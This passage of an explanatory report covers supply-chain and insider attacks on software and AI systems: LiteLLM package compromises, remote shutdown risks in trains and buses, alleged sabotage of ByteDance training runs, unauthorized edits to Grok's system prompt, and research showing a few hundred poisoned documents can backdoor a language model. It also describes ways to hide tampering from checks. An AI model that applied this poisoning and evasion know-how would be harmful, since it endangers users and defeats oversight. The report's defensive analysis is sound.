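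The damage lasted much longer than the exposure. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock linked an archive stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco. In May a different campaign had put malicious code into more than 170 other packages, including the official Python package of the French AI developer Mistral, according to LiteLLM (2026). LiteLLM was unaffected because it connects to Mistral's service without using the package.

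### LiteLLM, October 2026: approval from two stolen accounts

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's German report *LiteLLM*, the company began signing its container images, ran releases through a private repository, and let only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, publish them. Even so, on 21 October its own release system built, signed and published a malicious version.

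The attack started with a mistake in May, when someone at LiteLLM put a file containing a master key into a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), The Vanguard USA's summary of the company's analysis, says that an attacker used the master key on 10 October to obtain the login token of the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. With the owner's rights, the attacker then stole tokens from two more engineers.

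Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes together. The attacker changed the release process to take its code from a repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. One stolen account started the release, another approved it, and a third then deleted the records. As at SolarWinds, the official source code stayed clean, but the build produced software that didn't match it.

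Two-person approval is one of the main defences against insiders, but here one outsider satisfied it with two stolen tokens. The rule LiteLLM had just relaxed would have been harder to defeat because it depended on a physical laptop. A utility's second approval of a new model should likewise require something an attacker cannot copy over the internet, such as a hardware key that a person has to touch.

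The October version was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and The Vanguard USA cites an estimate by the cloud security firm Wiz that it was downloaded 49,000 times. The malicious code ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even if no program there used LiteLLM. The attacker soon tested stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, which suggests the aim was to run models at other people's expense.

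Both attacks stole credentials, but a saboteur could use the same access. If a control-room assistant uses LiteLLM, every question to the model and every answer passes through LiteLLM. Malicious code there could change a recommended switching action without altering the model. Stolen cloud credentials could also let an attacker replace the model's weights in a supplier's storage.

### Waiting before installing

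PyPI now advises developers to wait before installing a new release, for example for three days. As in a staged rollout, other people then install it first. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases. It would not have helped against the XZ Utils backdoor, which took five weeks to discover, or against the infected versions of Orion, which were available for months.

If everyone waited to install new releases, fewer users would notice problems early. PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users during the March attack, some of which may have come from people who had installed the package. But PyPI also relies on security researchers, who can scan new releases without waiting. PyPI warns against delaying urgent security fixes, and some update tools exempt them from the delay.

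Developers can take the same precautions with a model hub, a public site from which they download trained weights. They can pin an exact version, record its checksum and wait before installing a new version. Some older file formats for weights can carry program code that runs when someone opens the file, and scanners can look for such code. Waiting gives less protection against a backdoor in the weights themselves, because researchers cannot read weights the way they read LiteLLM's malicious code.

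## Newag trains and Yutong buses: when the manufacturer keeps remote access

At SolarWinds and LiteLLM, attackers took over a supplier's means of publishing updates. A supplier could also send a harmful update itself, with a genuine digital signature. Two disputes about vehicles are relevant to this risk, though neither involved a trained model. In Poland, security researchers say that trains built by Newag contained code that stopped them from running after a stay in a rival's workshop, which Newag denies. In Norway, a bus operator found that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could access a bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network, but found no sign that Yutong had misused this access.

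### Trains that would not start

Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), an independent Polish workshop, serviced one of Newag's Impuls regional trains and then could not get it to start. Several more trains serviced by SPS, and one serviced by another workshop, failed in the same way. Newag blamed the workshops. SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who had a week to find the cause. Gizmodo reports that the operator planned to send the trains to Newag for more expensive servicing after that week.

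The researchers compared the software of locked trains with that of trains still running, which showed them where to look. They had only the compiled program, so they spent months working out what it did. They say they found three kinds of condition that would lock a train:

- **Lack of movement.** The train had not run at 60 km/h for at least three minutes in more than 10 days, as one of the researchers explained in a talk that PC Gamer covered. 404 Media gives the limit as 21 days, perhaps because the software differed between trains.
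- **Location.** The train's GPS had placed it for more than 10 days in one of several listed areas. According to Kaspersky's *Hacking a train*, these matched independent repair shops. The code also listed Newag's own workshops, but the lock did not apply there.
- **Date.** The code in one train was due to disable the compressor on 21 December, and a Newag train did have a compressor fault on that date.

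The locked trains displayed error codes for faults that did not exist, and a combination of keys in the driver's cab could unlock the trains. The list of competitors' workshops is the strongest evidence that somebody meant to stop outside repairs, though it does not by itself prove who wrote the code. The list is much harder to explain innocently than the idle timer, which might have been meant to force an inspection after a long stop.

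### Newag's denial and its lawsuits

Newag has always denied programming its trains to fail in other companies' workshops. After the researchers went public in late 2023, it demanded that operators take the repaired trains out of service, saying that someone had "hacked" them and they might be unsafe. 404 Media found nothing to support that claim.

Newag's own lawsuit later weakened the claim that the Dragon Sector researchers had planted the locks. The copyright case against SPS and the researchers opened in Warsaw in August 2024. Woźniak's *Newag admits* quotes a statement in the suit that Dragon Sector's work did not involve installing modified software, and if that is true, the researchers cannot have planted the locks.

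Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) describes two lawsuits that Newag was pursuing in March 2026. In Warsaw, Newag was claiming more than 6.4 million złoty for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and in Gdańsk more than 5.1 million, partly for damage to its reputation. Spider's Web reported no judgment in either case and no result from an inquiry by Poland's competition office. Prosecutors had also taken up the matter, and SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the trains' downtime, according to Krechetov and Savenkova.

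European court rulings allow people to analyse software to correct errors. The parties disagree about whether Dragon Sector stayed within that exception. Even if the researchers win, other workshops may hesitate to inspect a manufacturer's code when doing so could lead to years of litigation.

### A bus inside a mountain

In late October 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the neighbouring county of Akershus, published the results of a test on two electric buses, a new Yutong and a three-year-old model from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. The testers drove them inside a mountain at Sandvika, where the rock blocked outside signals.

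According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the Yutong bus could receive software over the air, while the VDL bus could not. Yutong had direct access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics. A Romanian SIM card also gave access to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. Its account doesn't describe anyone doing so.

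The testers also looked for surveillance and found that the cameras had no internet connection. Electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) reports that the bus's systems were "barely integrated" and that little effort had been made to hide the remote connection, though one would expect a secret backdoor to be hidden. According to ScandAsia, Ruter stressed that it had no evidence of misuse.

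Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says the unit that communicates with the outside world has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or brakes. It also says that updates affect only comfort, displays and diagnostics, and that the operator must approve each one.

Ruter also says nobody can drive the buses remotely, so the disagreement is about whether anyone can stop them remotely. Yutong's list of protected systems does not mention the battery, and a bus without power cannot move. Yutong also advertises its fleet-management platform as offering automatic speed limits in chosen zones. That feature may only warn the driver, and the Norwegian buses may not have it. But if it acts on the motor, it is hard to reconcile with Yutong's statement about propulsion.

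According to Newsday, the Danish operator Movia told the Associated Press that advisers from a Norwegian university had since concluded that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. Taking control is harder than switching off the power, so this finding does not rule out a remote shutdown. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that a remote shutdown was technically possible but found no evidence of one, according to DonanımHaber's *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi*. Yutong probably could disable a bus, though nobody has published a demonstration.

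### Why a valid signature does not help

If Yutong signed an update that disabled the battery, the signature would be valid and the bus would install it. Rules that require manufacturers to sign vehicle updates therefore protect owners from outsiders, but not from the manufacturer.

A manufacturer might sabotage its own vehicles to win repair work, as critics suspect Newag did, or because its government ordered it to. An intruder in its systems could also send updates in its name. Ruter reports that experts found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and that the platform's provider has since fixed them.

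In its August 2026 consultation paper, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse*, Norway's transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, judges it improbable that Chinese actors would directly attack Chinese vehicle brands. Commercial interest is one good reason to agree. Yutong has exported nearly 110,000 buses, according to Thubron in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*, and could lose much of that market if a single case of sabotage were proven.

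A government could still benefit from the manufacturer's access without ever using it. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that threatening to disable a country's transport might be enough to coerce that country. The Norwegian ministry points to a simpler form of pressure, withholding spare parts or service, which requires no access to the software.

### What an owner can do, and at what cost

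An owner can insist on approving every update, as Yutong says operators already do. But if the approval screen is part of Yutong's own software, Yutong could bypass it. Ruter is therefore building firewalls that it controls. This is practical because the bus's critical systems have only one connection to the outside, but Ruter expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated and harder to isolate.

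The owner also needs some basis for approving an update. Ruter can delay the signals to a bus and examine an update before it arrives, and an operator could then try the update on a test vehicle. The operator would have to pay for the vehicle and for specialists, and urgent security fixes would arrive later. Tests and staged rollouts would also miss conditions like those Dragon Sector describes. A test train that ran every day would never sit idle for ten days, and one parked in its owner's yard would never be at the coordinates of a workshop that competes with the manufacturer.

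Reading the code is a better way to find such conditions, but Dragon Sector needed months to do it, even with locked trains to compare with working ones. A purchase contract could give the owner the source code and the right to inspect it, which would also remove much of the legal risk. Manufacturers may charge heavily for this or refuse, and few bus companies employ anyone who could inspect the code. The owner would also have to check that the installed program was built from that source code, because the program SolarWinds shipped did not match its source code.

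Disconnecting the vehicle stops remote commands but makes maintenance slower. Ruter has 305 Chinese-made buses in a fleet of 1,401, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*. If a technician needed half an hour to update each one by cable, updating all 305 would take about 150 hours. Catenaa, which is not a strong source, reports that Danish authorities found that removing the SIM card would also disable important operating systems. Disconnecting the Newag trains would not have stopped them from locking, because the software checked the conditions for locking on board.

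Buying from several suppliers limits the damage any one of them can do, and doesn't require the owner to understand any code. Suppose one manufacturer supplies 60% of a country's buses and has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of disabling them all in a given year. With three manufacturers supplying 20% each, and a 1% risk for each, the chance that at least one fleet stops rises to about 3%, but the loss is then usually 20% of the buses. The average loss is 0.6% of the buses per year either way, but the chance of losing the full 60% falls from 1% to one in a million if the three risks are independent. They are not independent if one government can give orders to all three companies, so the suppliers should also come from different countries.

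### What governments required in 2025 and 2026

Most governments investigated or made proposals, but few imposed firm requirements. Norway has gone furthest on buses. Chinese models rose from none of Norway's new bus registrations in 2018 to 65% in 2025, according to Bussmagasinet's *Norge* (2026). The country's roads authority expects them to make up about 60% of all its buses by 2033 if nothing changes.

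Since 1 July 2026, Norwegian law has explicitly stated that public buyers may set security requirements and should consider doing so where relevant. The transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) acknowledges that buyers already had this power and that counties rarely used it. In August it proposed advising buyers to get a substantial share of their buses from countries with which Norway cooperates on security, and to spread orders across manufacturers and countries. It also asked whether to cap the share from other countries.

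The ministry would let counties buy diesel buses where electric ones from approved countries are technically unsuitable or much more expensive. It stresses that modern buses in general have this weakness, so a diesel bus from the same manufacturer would be no safer. It could not estimate the cost. The industry association NHO Transport (2025) had already warned of large losses for bus and leasing companies and asked for clear rules.

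The ministry also wants to know whether disconnection is practical. In *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18* (2026), it instructs the roads authority to report by February 2027 on how buses would cope over time without a network connection.

In *Independent Testing to Verify Cybersecurity Capabilities of Electric Public Bus Manufacturer* (2026), Singapore's transport ministry said manufacturers had assured the regulator that their buses could not be controlled remotely. The ministry said the regulator was doing further checks.

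In January 2026 Britain had no plans to block Yutong's buses, but in August its government sought much broader powers. The powers would let ministers order companies in transport, energy, water and health to stop buying from a supplier, or to disable or remove equipment already installed. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) explains that ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly. Secrecy may avoid a diplomatic quarrel, but other owners of the same equipment would not learn that the government considered it a risk. An order to remove equipment helps only if the owner can replace it.

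### When the model runs on the vendor's server

Ruter's experts warn that the risk will grow as buses gain driver assistance and autonomy. It grows further if the vendor runs the model on its own computers. Suppose a pumping station sends its readings to a vendor every few seconds and receives a pump speed in return. The vendor can change the weights, the surrounding code or the settings between readings. The utility receives no new file that it could delay, test or compare with an approved copy, so its right to approve updates depends on the vendor honouring the contract.

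The utility could send the same test readings every day and check whether the answers change. That would reveal an ordinary change of model, provided the system normally gives the same output for the same input. But a dishonest vendor could recognise the test and answer it with the old model. The utility could avoid this by checking real commands against those from its own approved copy of the model, but with that copy it could run the model on site and would not need the vendor's server.

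A vendor could also treat some customers worse than others. It might give slightly worse pump speeds to a utility that had hired a rival for maintenance. The utility's energy bill would rise, but no pump would stop and prompt an investigation. Dragon Sector could copy the trains' software because it was stored on board. A hosted model runs on the vendor's servers, so a vendor under suspicion could restore the unaltered version before an inspector arrived. The only evidence left might be the utility's own record of every reading and command, which would show what the model did but not why.

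If the model runs on the utility's own computers, the utility can again approve, delay and test updates. For a small predictive model the extra hardware may cost little, though the vendor has to hand over the model's weights. A large language model needs far more computing power, so a utility may reasonably leave one on the vendor's server if the model only drafts reports. If a hosted model controls a pump, the station needs a simple pressure rule in its own controller to take over when the vendor's service stops.

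## ByteDance and xAI: staff who changed AI systems from inside

A vendor that hosts a model can change it between one reading and the next, and so can any employee with the right access. Two AI companies have said publicly that someone inside tampered with their systems. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accuses an intern of interfering with colleagues' training runs in the summer of 2024. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says someone twice changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without approval in 2025. Neither case affected infrastructure. People noticed both because the effects were obvious. ByteDance's training runs kept failing, and Grok brought up South African politics in conversations about other things.

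### What ByteDance alleged and what a court decided

凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) describes a notice that ByteDance sent to staff on 5 November 2024. In it, the company said that a former intern had written and altered code in June and July to attack the training runs of his own team's research project, because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources. The intern was Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University who had worked at ByteDance since 2021. The company dismissed him in August and left further discipline to the university. ByteDance insiders say the company sued him because he then repeatedly denied the attacks, blamed other interns and complained to the police about false rumours.

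ByteDance asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Chinese companies often sue employees, but Mo and Goh of Reuters call it unusual to sue an intern for so much.

Rumours online had put the damage much higher. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, describes posts claiming losses of up to $10 million, and other rumours involved 8,000 of the processors used to train models. ByteDance called the larger figures "seriously exaggerated" and said its commercial projects and large models were unaffected. It had reason to play down the damage in public. In court it had an incentive to claim more, yet it asked for about a ninth of the rumoured $10 million. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the claim was in line with the direct losses, including wasted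 computing time.

The court found Tian in breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). It rejected ByteDance's claims for 8 million yuan and an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026. Reports differ on whether Tian also lost his pay. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, citing a Bloomberg interview, says he forfeited all his wages on top of the 500,000 yuan. Tian says the 500,000 equals his three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the same money may have been counted twice.

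### Two accounts of the tampering

The reported judgment doesn't establish how much Tian did, but he no longer denies interfering. In a podcast published on 12 October 2026, he said a new intern had been taking other people's computing resources and stopping their programs, and the team's leader had done nothing about complaints. Tian had GPT write a program that stalled or stopped the other intern's jobs. He said he used it by hand about five times in roughly ten days, according to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026). He called his motive a simple kind of justice, admitted the method was wrong, and denied that he had wanted more processors for himself.

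Former colleagues replied with a long document, which three people have backed under their own names. 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) summarises it. The colleagues say the trouble began in March 2024, when training of an image generator called LlamaGen kept stalling. It stopped stalling after a researcher downloaded a fresh copy of T5, a ready-made language model that LlamaGen used to interpret text. The team later found that someone had altered the T5 weights in a shared folder. From April the failures spread to Goku, a larger video project. The same code would run well one day and fail the next, and engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle looked for the cause.

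Such faults are hard to trace because large training runs spread the work over many machines. Each machine calculates how the weights should change, and the system averages the results. Suppose 99 machines correctly calculate a change of +1 to some weight and one altered machine returns −99. The average is zero, so the weight does not change. Engineers then have to work out whether the hardware, the data, the settings or the code is at fault.

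The document says that on 30 July a team member happened to notice strange edits to one machine's copy of PyTorch, a standard program for building models. The edits were in the part that feeds data into training. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. The next day the team found code in Tian's personal folder that appeared designed to disrupt training. Some of the scripts allegedly used administrator rights to replace PyTorch's files, then restored the files' original dates and permissions so that the changes would look like random faults. The colleagues also say Tian attended the meetings where they tried to find the cause.

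快科技 rightly warns that these are one side's claims. They are detailed, and 凤凰网科技 found that two of the three named witnesses were joint first authors on the Goku project. But the document's claims go beyond ByteDance's notice, which covers two months and one research project. Large training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and a team that has found a saboteur may blame him for every earlier crash. The login record is good evidence about one machine in late July but much weaker evidence about a shared folder in March.

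If the claim about T5 is true, an insider changed a model's weights and the team fixed the damage by accident, before anyone knew of the change.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation with its language model. Users normally don't see it. The model receives these instructions together with the user's question, so adding one sentence can change the answers in every conversation at once, without changing the weights.

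In February 2025 some users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network. The reasoning Grok displayed referred to an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the instruction without asking anyone, thinking it would help. The company removed it.

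At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began to talk about "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's earnings. xAI said the change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the review process for prompts. The company did not name the person or explain how they did it, so outsiders can't tell whether a junior engineer found a gap or someone senior overrode the rule.

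xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It published the prompts within days and was still updating them in July. That month Grok praised Hitler, and readers of the public file could see that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line. It then blamed mainly an update to other code, upstream of the bot, which had fed it old instructions for 16 hours. xAI published prompts but not that code, so the public file did not contain everything that shaped Grok's answers.

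Outsiders also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. The extra review is even harder to assess, because xAI has said little about how it works and there seems to have been no independent audit. xAI described the July failure as the result of the company's own update, so it doesn't show that anyone broke the new rules. The review either missed the problem or did not cover that code.

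A saboteur with the same access to a control-room assistant would choose a less noticeable instruction, such as one to treat low-pressure alarms from one district as a known sensor fault. The assistant would answer every other question normally, and operators would have no reason to read its prompt until a water main burst in that district.

### Access that ends with the task

Under the principle of least privilege, each account can do only what its owner's current task requires. The system has to enforce this, as a Beijing company discovered in September 2024. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), which follows the prosecutors' account, describes an engineer surnamed Wang who worked in a team that made short dramas with AI. The company moved the team to a new group of servers and announced three times that the team would lose the right to use the old ones. Wang confirmed that he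 had read the announcement, but nobody disabled his login.

Four weeks after the move, Wang logged in to the old servers, where the company's AI games department kept its files. He used the highest administrator rights to force-delete everything in the folder, then went home. Prosecutors say he wanted the storage space to run an outside acquaintance's models on the company's computers. By the time maintenance staff noticed, 17 hours later, 89 terabytes had been deleted, including training material and models the department had developed. Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison, and an appeal court upheld the sentence.

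Three limits would each have helped. Wang's access to the old servers could have expired on the day of the move. His account could have lacked the right to delete another department's files, which it never needed. An automatic alarm could have paused any unusually large deletion. At a steady rate, 89 terabytes in 17 hours is a little over 5 terabytes an hour, so a pause after ten minutes would have kept the loss below one terabyte.

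Tian and the colleagues agree that an intern at ByteDance could interfere with other people's training runs. Tian says the other intern had administrator rights and openly stopped people's programs, while the colleagues say Tian's scripts secretly used such rights. A scheduling program could have given each person a fixed share of the processors and let users stop only their own jobs. This would have removed the means of interfering and, on Tian's account, the cause of the quarrel.

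Least privilege can't cover everyone, because somebody has to administer the servers.

### Approving a change and putting it into service

With two-person approval, a change takes effect only after a second authorised person accepts it. The approval should apply to the exact text or file, which the system identifies by its checksum. If the author alters one character afterwards, the checksum changes and the approval lapses.

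The system should also choose the reviewer at random. Suppose two of the 100 engineers who may approve changes are saboteurs working together. If engineers can pick their own reviewers, each saboteur will pick the other, but a random choice from the remaining 99 has only about a 1% chance of selecting the accomplice. An honest reviewer may still miss a cleverly disguised fault, and stolen accounts can defeat the rule, as they did at LiteLLM.

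xAI already required review in May 2025, so its difficulty was that someone could put a prompt into service without it. The remedy is to separate the right to write a change from the right to deploy it. An engineer submits a new prompt, a colleague approves it, and a deployment program fetches the approved version and installs it. Only that program has the credentials to change the live system. An engineer who wants to skip the review then has no account that can do so.

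This moves the danger to whoever maintains the deployment program, so changes to it need the same approval. Companies can keep an emergency account for urgent repairs if every use alerts several people at once and a reviewer examines the change within hours. Someone might still use the account to cause harm, but others would notice.

### Records an administrator cannot rewrite

If the colleagues are right, file dates were unreliable evidence at ByteDance, because someone with administrator rights on a machine can set them to anything. The login records were more useful, but an ordinary log can be altered too if it is stored on a machine the saboteur controls.

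One remedy is to link the log entries by including in each one a checksum of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 40 in a log of 100, it will no longer match the checksum in entry 41. A saboteur could quickly recalculate the checksums in entries 41 to 100, so the machine sends its latest checksum every few minutes to a computer that another department runs. A rewritten log will not match the checksum stored there. A saboteur can still switch the logging off, but the missing messages will alert the other department.

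Besides logging who changes files, a company can detect the changes automatically. Before each training run, a program can calculate the checksums of the shared components and compare them with an approved list. A saboteur could not hide a change by restoring the file's date, because the checksum depends only on the contents. According to the colleagues, the altered components were PyTorch and the T5 weights, which rarely need to change. A comparison could have exposed both alterations at the next run, but the team spent months looking for a fault. The checking program should run on a separate machine, since an administrator could otherwise alter it along with the files.

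Comparing checksums with an approved list works better for a live system than for the researchers' own code, which changes many times a day and has no approved version. The server that sends Grok its prompt could calculate the prompt's checksum each time and raise an alarm if it isn't on the list. In May 2025, when xAI's users discovered a change to the prompt by noticing strange answers, this check would have detected it in seconds. For a pump controller, the list should cover the limits and setpoints as well as the weights.

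### RAND's levels and what they leave out

The best-known standard for protecting AI models comes from RAND, an American research institute. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
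| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Those groups' highest-priority operations |

RAND's advice includes keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people access them, and running a programme against insider threats. RAND judged that companies could not yet achieve SL5 and would need help from government security agencies to do so. In February 2025 Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels to state how well it should protect models that reach certain dangerous capabilities.

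These measures only partly protect against tampering, because a saboteur needs to change something inside the system rather than copy data out of it. If a company limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy one terabyte of weights, which would leave time to catch him. The same limit wouldn't stop an employee from adding a sentence to a prompt or changing some of the stored weights. Encrypting stored weights stops outsiders from reading them, but it doesn't prevent tampering by an engineer whose work requires opening and saving them.

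Preventing theft and detecting tampering can conflict. Keeping fewer copies makes theft harder, but checking for tampering requires at least one approved copy that the people who edit the working version cannot reach. Secrecy also leaves fewer colleagues who might notice something odd. A company has to plan ahead if it wants to keep a sealed reference copy and let more people see checksums than weights.

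Banerjee and Aarne argue that no framework like RAND's exists for integrity. They imagine an attack in 2028 in which Chinese operatives steal the logins of engineers at an AI company and study how the company filters its training data. The operatives then write code that will pass the filters and plant it in public repositories. They never touch the weights, so approval rules for the weight file would not stop them. In this scenario, the company takes nine months to discover that its coding agent has been adding security holes to American software.

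Their defences come in four groups. Infrastructure security covers access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes against insider threats. Data auditing filters the training data and records where they came from. Model auditing looks for hidden behaviour in the finished model, and what they call AI control watches the model in use and blocks harmful actions. They also want the US government to do four things:

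- have intelligence agencies test AI companies' infrastructure, while private specialists try to poison advanced models;
- publish voluntary security guidance through its standards institute, NIST;
- set up a centre where AI companies and security agencies can share information about attacks;
- fund research on detecting compromised models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling AI systems.

The tests would be most relevant to insiders if the testers started with an ordinary engineer's login. Sharing information would also fill a gap. Outsiders know about the ByteDance case mostly from a lawsuit and a quarrel, and xAI explained its changes only after users had exposed them. A company would probably not disclose a case that was embarrassing or that outsiders hadn't noticed.

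Banerjee and Aarne treat poisoned training data as the main route of attack and give other routes lower priority. That is reasonable if the attacker is a foreign state that wants a lasting backdoor. But in the ByteDance and xAI cases, the alleged changes were to code, stored weights and prompts, which are easier for an insider to reach. A firm that sells pump controllers to waterworks would also have to adapt the proposals, because they are meant for the most advanced models.

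### What AI companies say about their own staff

When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its most capable models in May 2025, it said the measures included more than 100 controls, such as two-person approval for access to weights, tighter change management and a limit on the rate of outgoing data. But earlier that month, it had amended its policy so that this standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, the people best placed to tamper with a model. The policy defined them as people who had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or could request it.

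The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted staff access to sensitive projects, added fingerprint checks in some areas and blocked internet connections by default. Like most of Anthropic's measures, these are mainly designed to prevent theft, though restricting access also reduces the number of possible saboteurs.

Such statements describe the controls a company plans or has installed, but not how many employees can change a live model's weights or prompt without anyone else's approval, or whether anyone has tested that number. A utility that buys a hosted model can ask for the number in the contract.

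### An executive who can order both approvers

Two-person approval works only if the second person is free to refuse. If a chief executive tells both approvers to accept a change, the system will record two valid approvals. Banerjee and Aarne already count executives among the most worrying insiders, but an executive's authority creates a difficulty beyond access. Unlike an employee who secretly changes a prompt without authority, an executive who orders the same change may be setting company policy, and then by the usual definition nobody has violated the system's integrity.

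The Volkswagen case shows how weak internal objections can be. The company admitted in 2015 that about 11 million diesel cars contained software for cheating emissions tests. According to the statement of facts it agreed with US prosecutors in 2017, engineers had objected to the software in 2006, but a supervisor decided to go ahead and told them not to get caught. Requiring approval from more people in the same department would probably not have changed the outcome. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, which they could do without permission from anyone at the company.

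A company can give one of the two approvals to someone the executive can't dismiss, such as an outside auditor or an officer who reports to the board. The executive must also have no say in that person's pay or replacement. An auditor that gets most of its income from the company may still give way, and a founder who controls the board can replace the officer. Legal protection for employees who report an improper order helps in such cases, because the executive needs at least one engineer to carry it out.

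For infrastructure, the customer is the best candidate, because a utility that runs the model on its own computers can refuse a change no matter who at the vendor ordered it. The contract can also list changes that always need the customer's consent, such as raising a pressure limit. The vendor's chief executive then has no authority to make those changes without that consent, and making them secretly would clearly be tampering. The utility's own executives could also order a harmful change, so its pressure limits should also be built into equipment that no single manager can alter.

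### Whether strict controls slow research

Researchers object that their work consists of constant small changes. If 100 researchers in a laboratory each make ten changes a day, and each change needs five minutes of a colleague's time, reviews take 83 hours a day, or the full working day of about ten people. The delay may be a bigger loss than the reviewers' time, because an idea that takes ten minutes to test has to wait in a queue. Reviewers who face hundreds of trivial changes also stop reading them carefully, so the rule could weaken the protection it is meant to provide.

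Strict rules should apply only to changes that can reach other people. Researchers can freely edit their own experiments on machines that can't write to shared folders or live systems. Suppose 2% of the 1,000 daily changes affect shared software, stored weights or a deployed prompt. Reviewing those 20 changes for fifteen minutes each takes five hours a day, and reviewers can give them proper attention. The automatic comparisons and logs take almost none of the researchers' time.

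The division isn't perfect, because a saboteur can hide something in a private experiment that later becomes the product. When that happens, the company can review every change between the approved version and the experimental one. This is slow when there are many changes, and a reviewer can't read changes to weights at all. But sabotage also slows research. If the ByteDance colleagues are right, a team in three cities spent months on faults that a comparison of files could have traced in a day. A waterworks has even less reason to accept the risk for speed, since a model that controls pumps may change only a few times a year.

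## Experiments that alter a model's weights

If Tian Keyu's former colleagues are right, someone at ByteDance altered a language model's weights, and the team noticed only that training kept stalling. Researchers have altered weights in experiments to measure the effects. Some poison the data a model learns from, some edit the model directly, and others disturb the memory that holds the weights while the model runs. The access an attacker needs ranges from publishing text on the web to running a program on the same graphics card as the model. Most of these experiments used image classifiers or language models, so the measured effects don't carry over directly to a model that runs pumps.

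### Poisoned training data

A model learns a backdoor the same way it learns anything else. Suppose a supplier trains a pump controller on past operating records, and an attacker adds a few hundred false records in which three sensors show an odd combination of pressures and the pump runs at full speed. The trained model handles ordinary readings correctly, because most of its examples were sound, but it also runs the pump at full speed whenever it sees that combination. The attacker needs write access to the training records but not to the weights.

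In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted a backdoor in a detector of American road signs. They trained it on photographs that included stop signs with a small sticker, labelled as speed-limit signs. The detector worked about as well as a clean one on ordinary signs, but it read more than 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. After they retrained the model to recognise Swedish signs, the sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. A buyer who adapts a ready-made model to a new job can therefore inherit its backdoor.

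### Why 250 documents can be enough

Poisoning a large language model once looked impractical because researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, of a very large amount of training text. A model with 13 billion parameters (its weights) might train on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At an average of 1,680 tokens per document, 0.1% of that is about 155,000 documents.

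Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that adding 250 poisoned documents to a language model's training text was enough to make it write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

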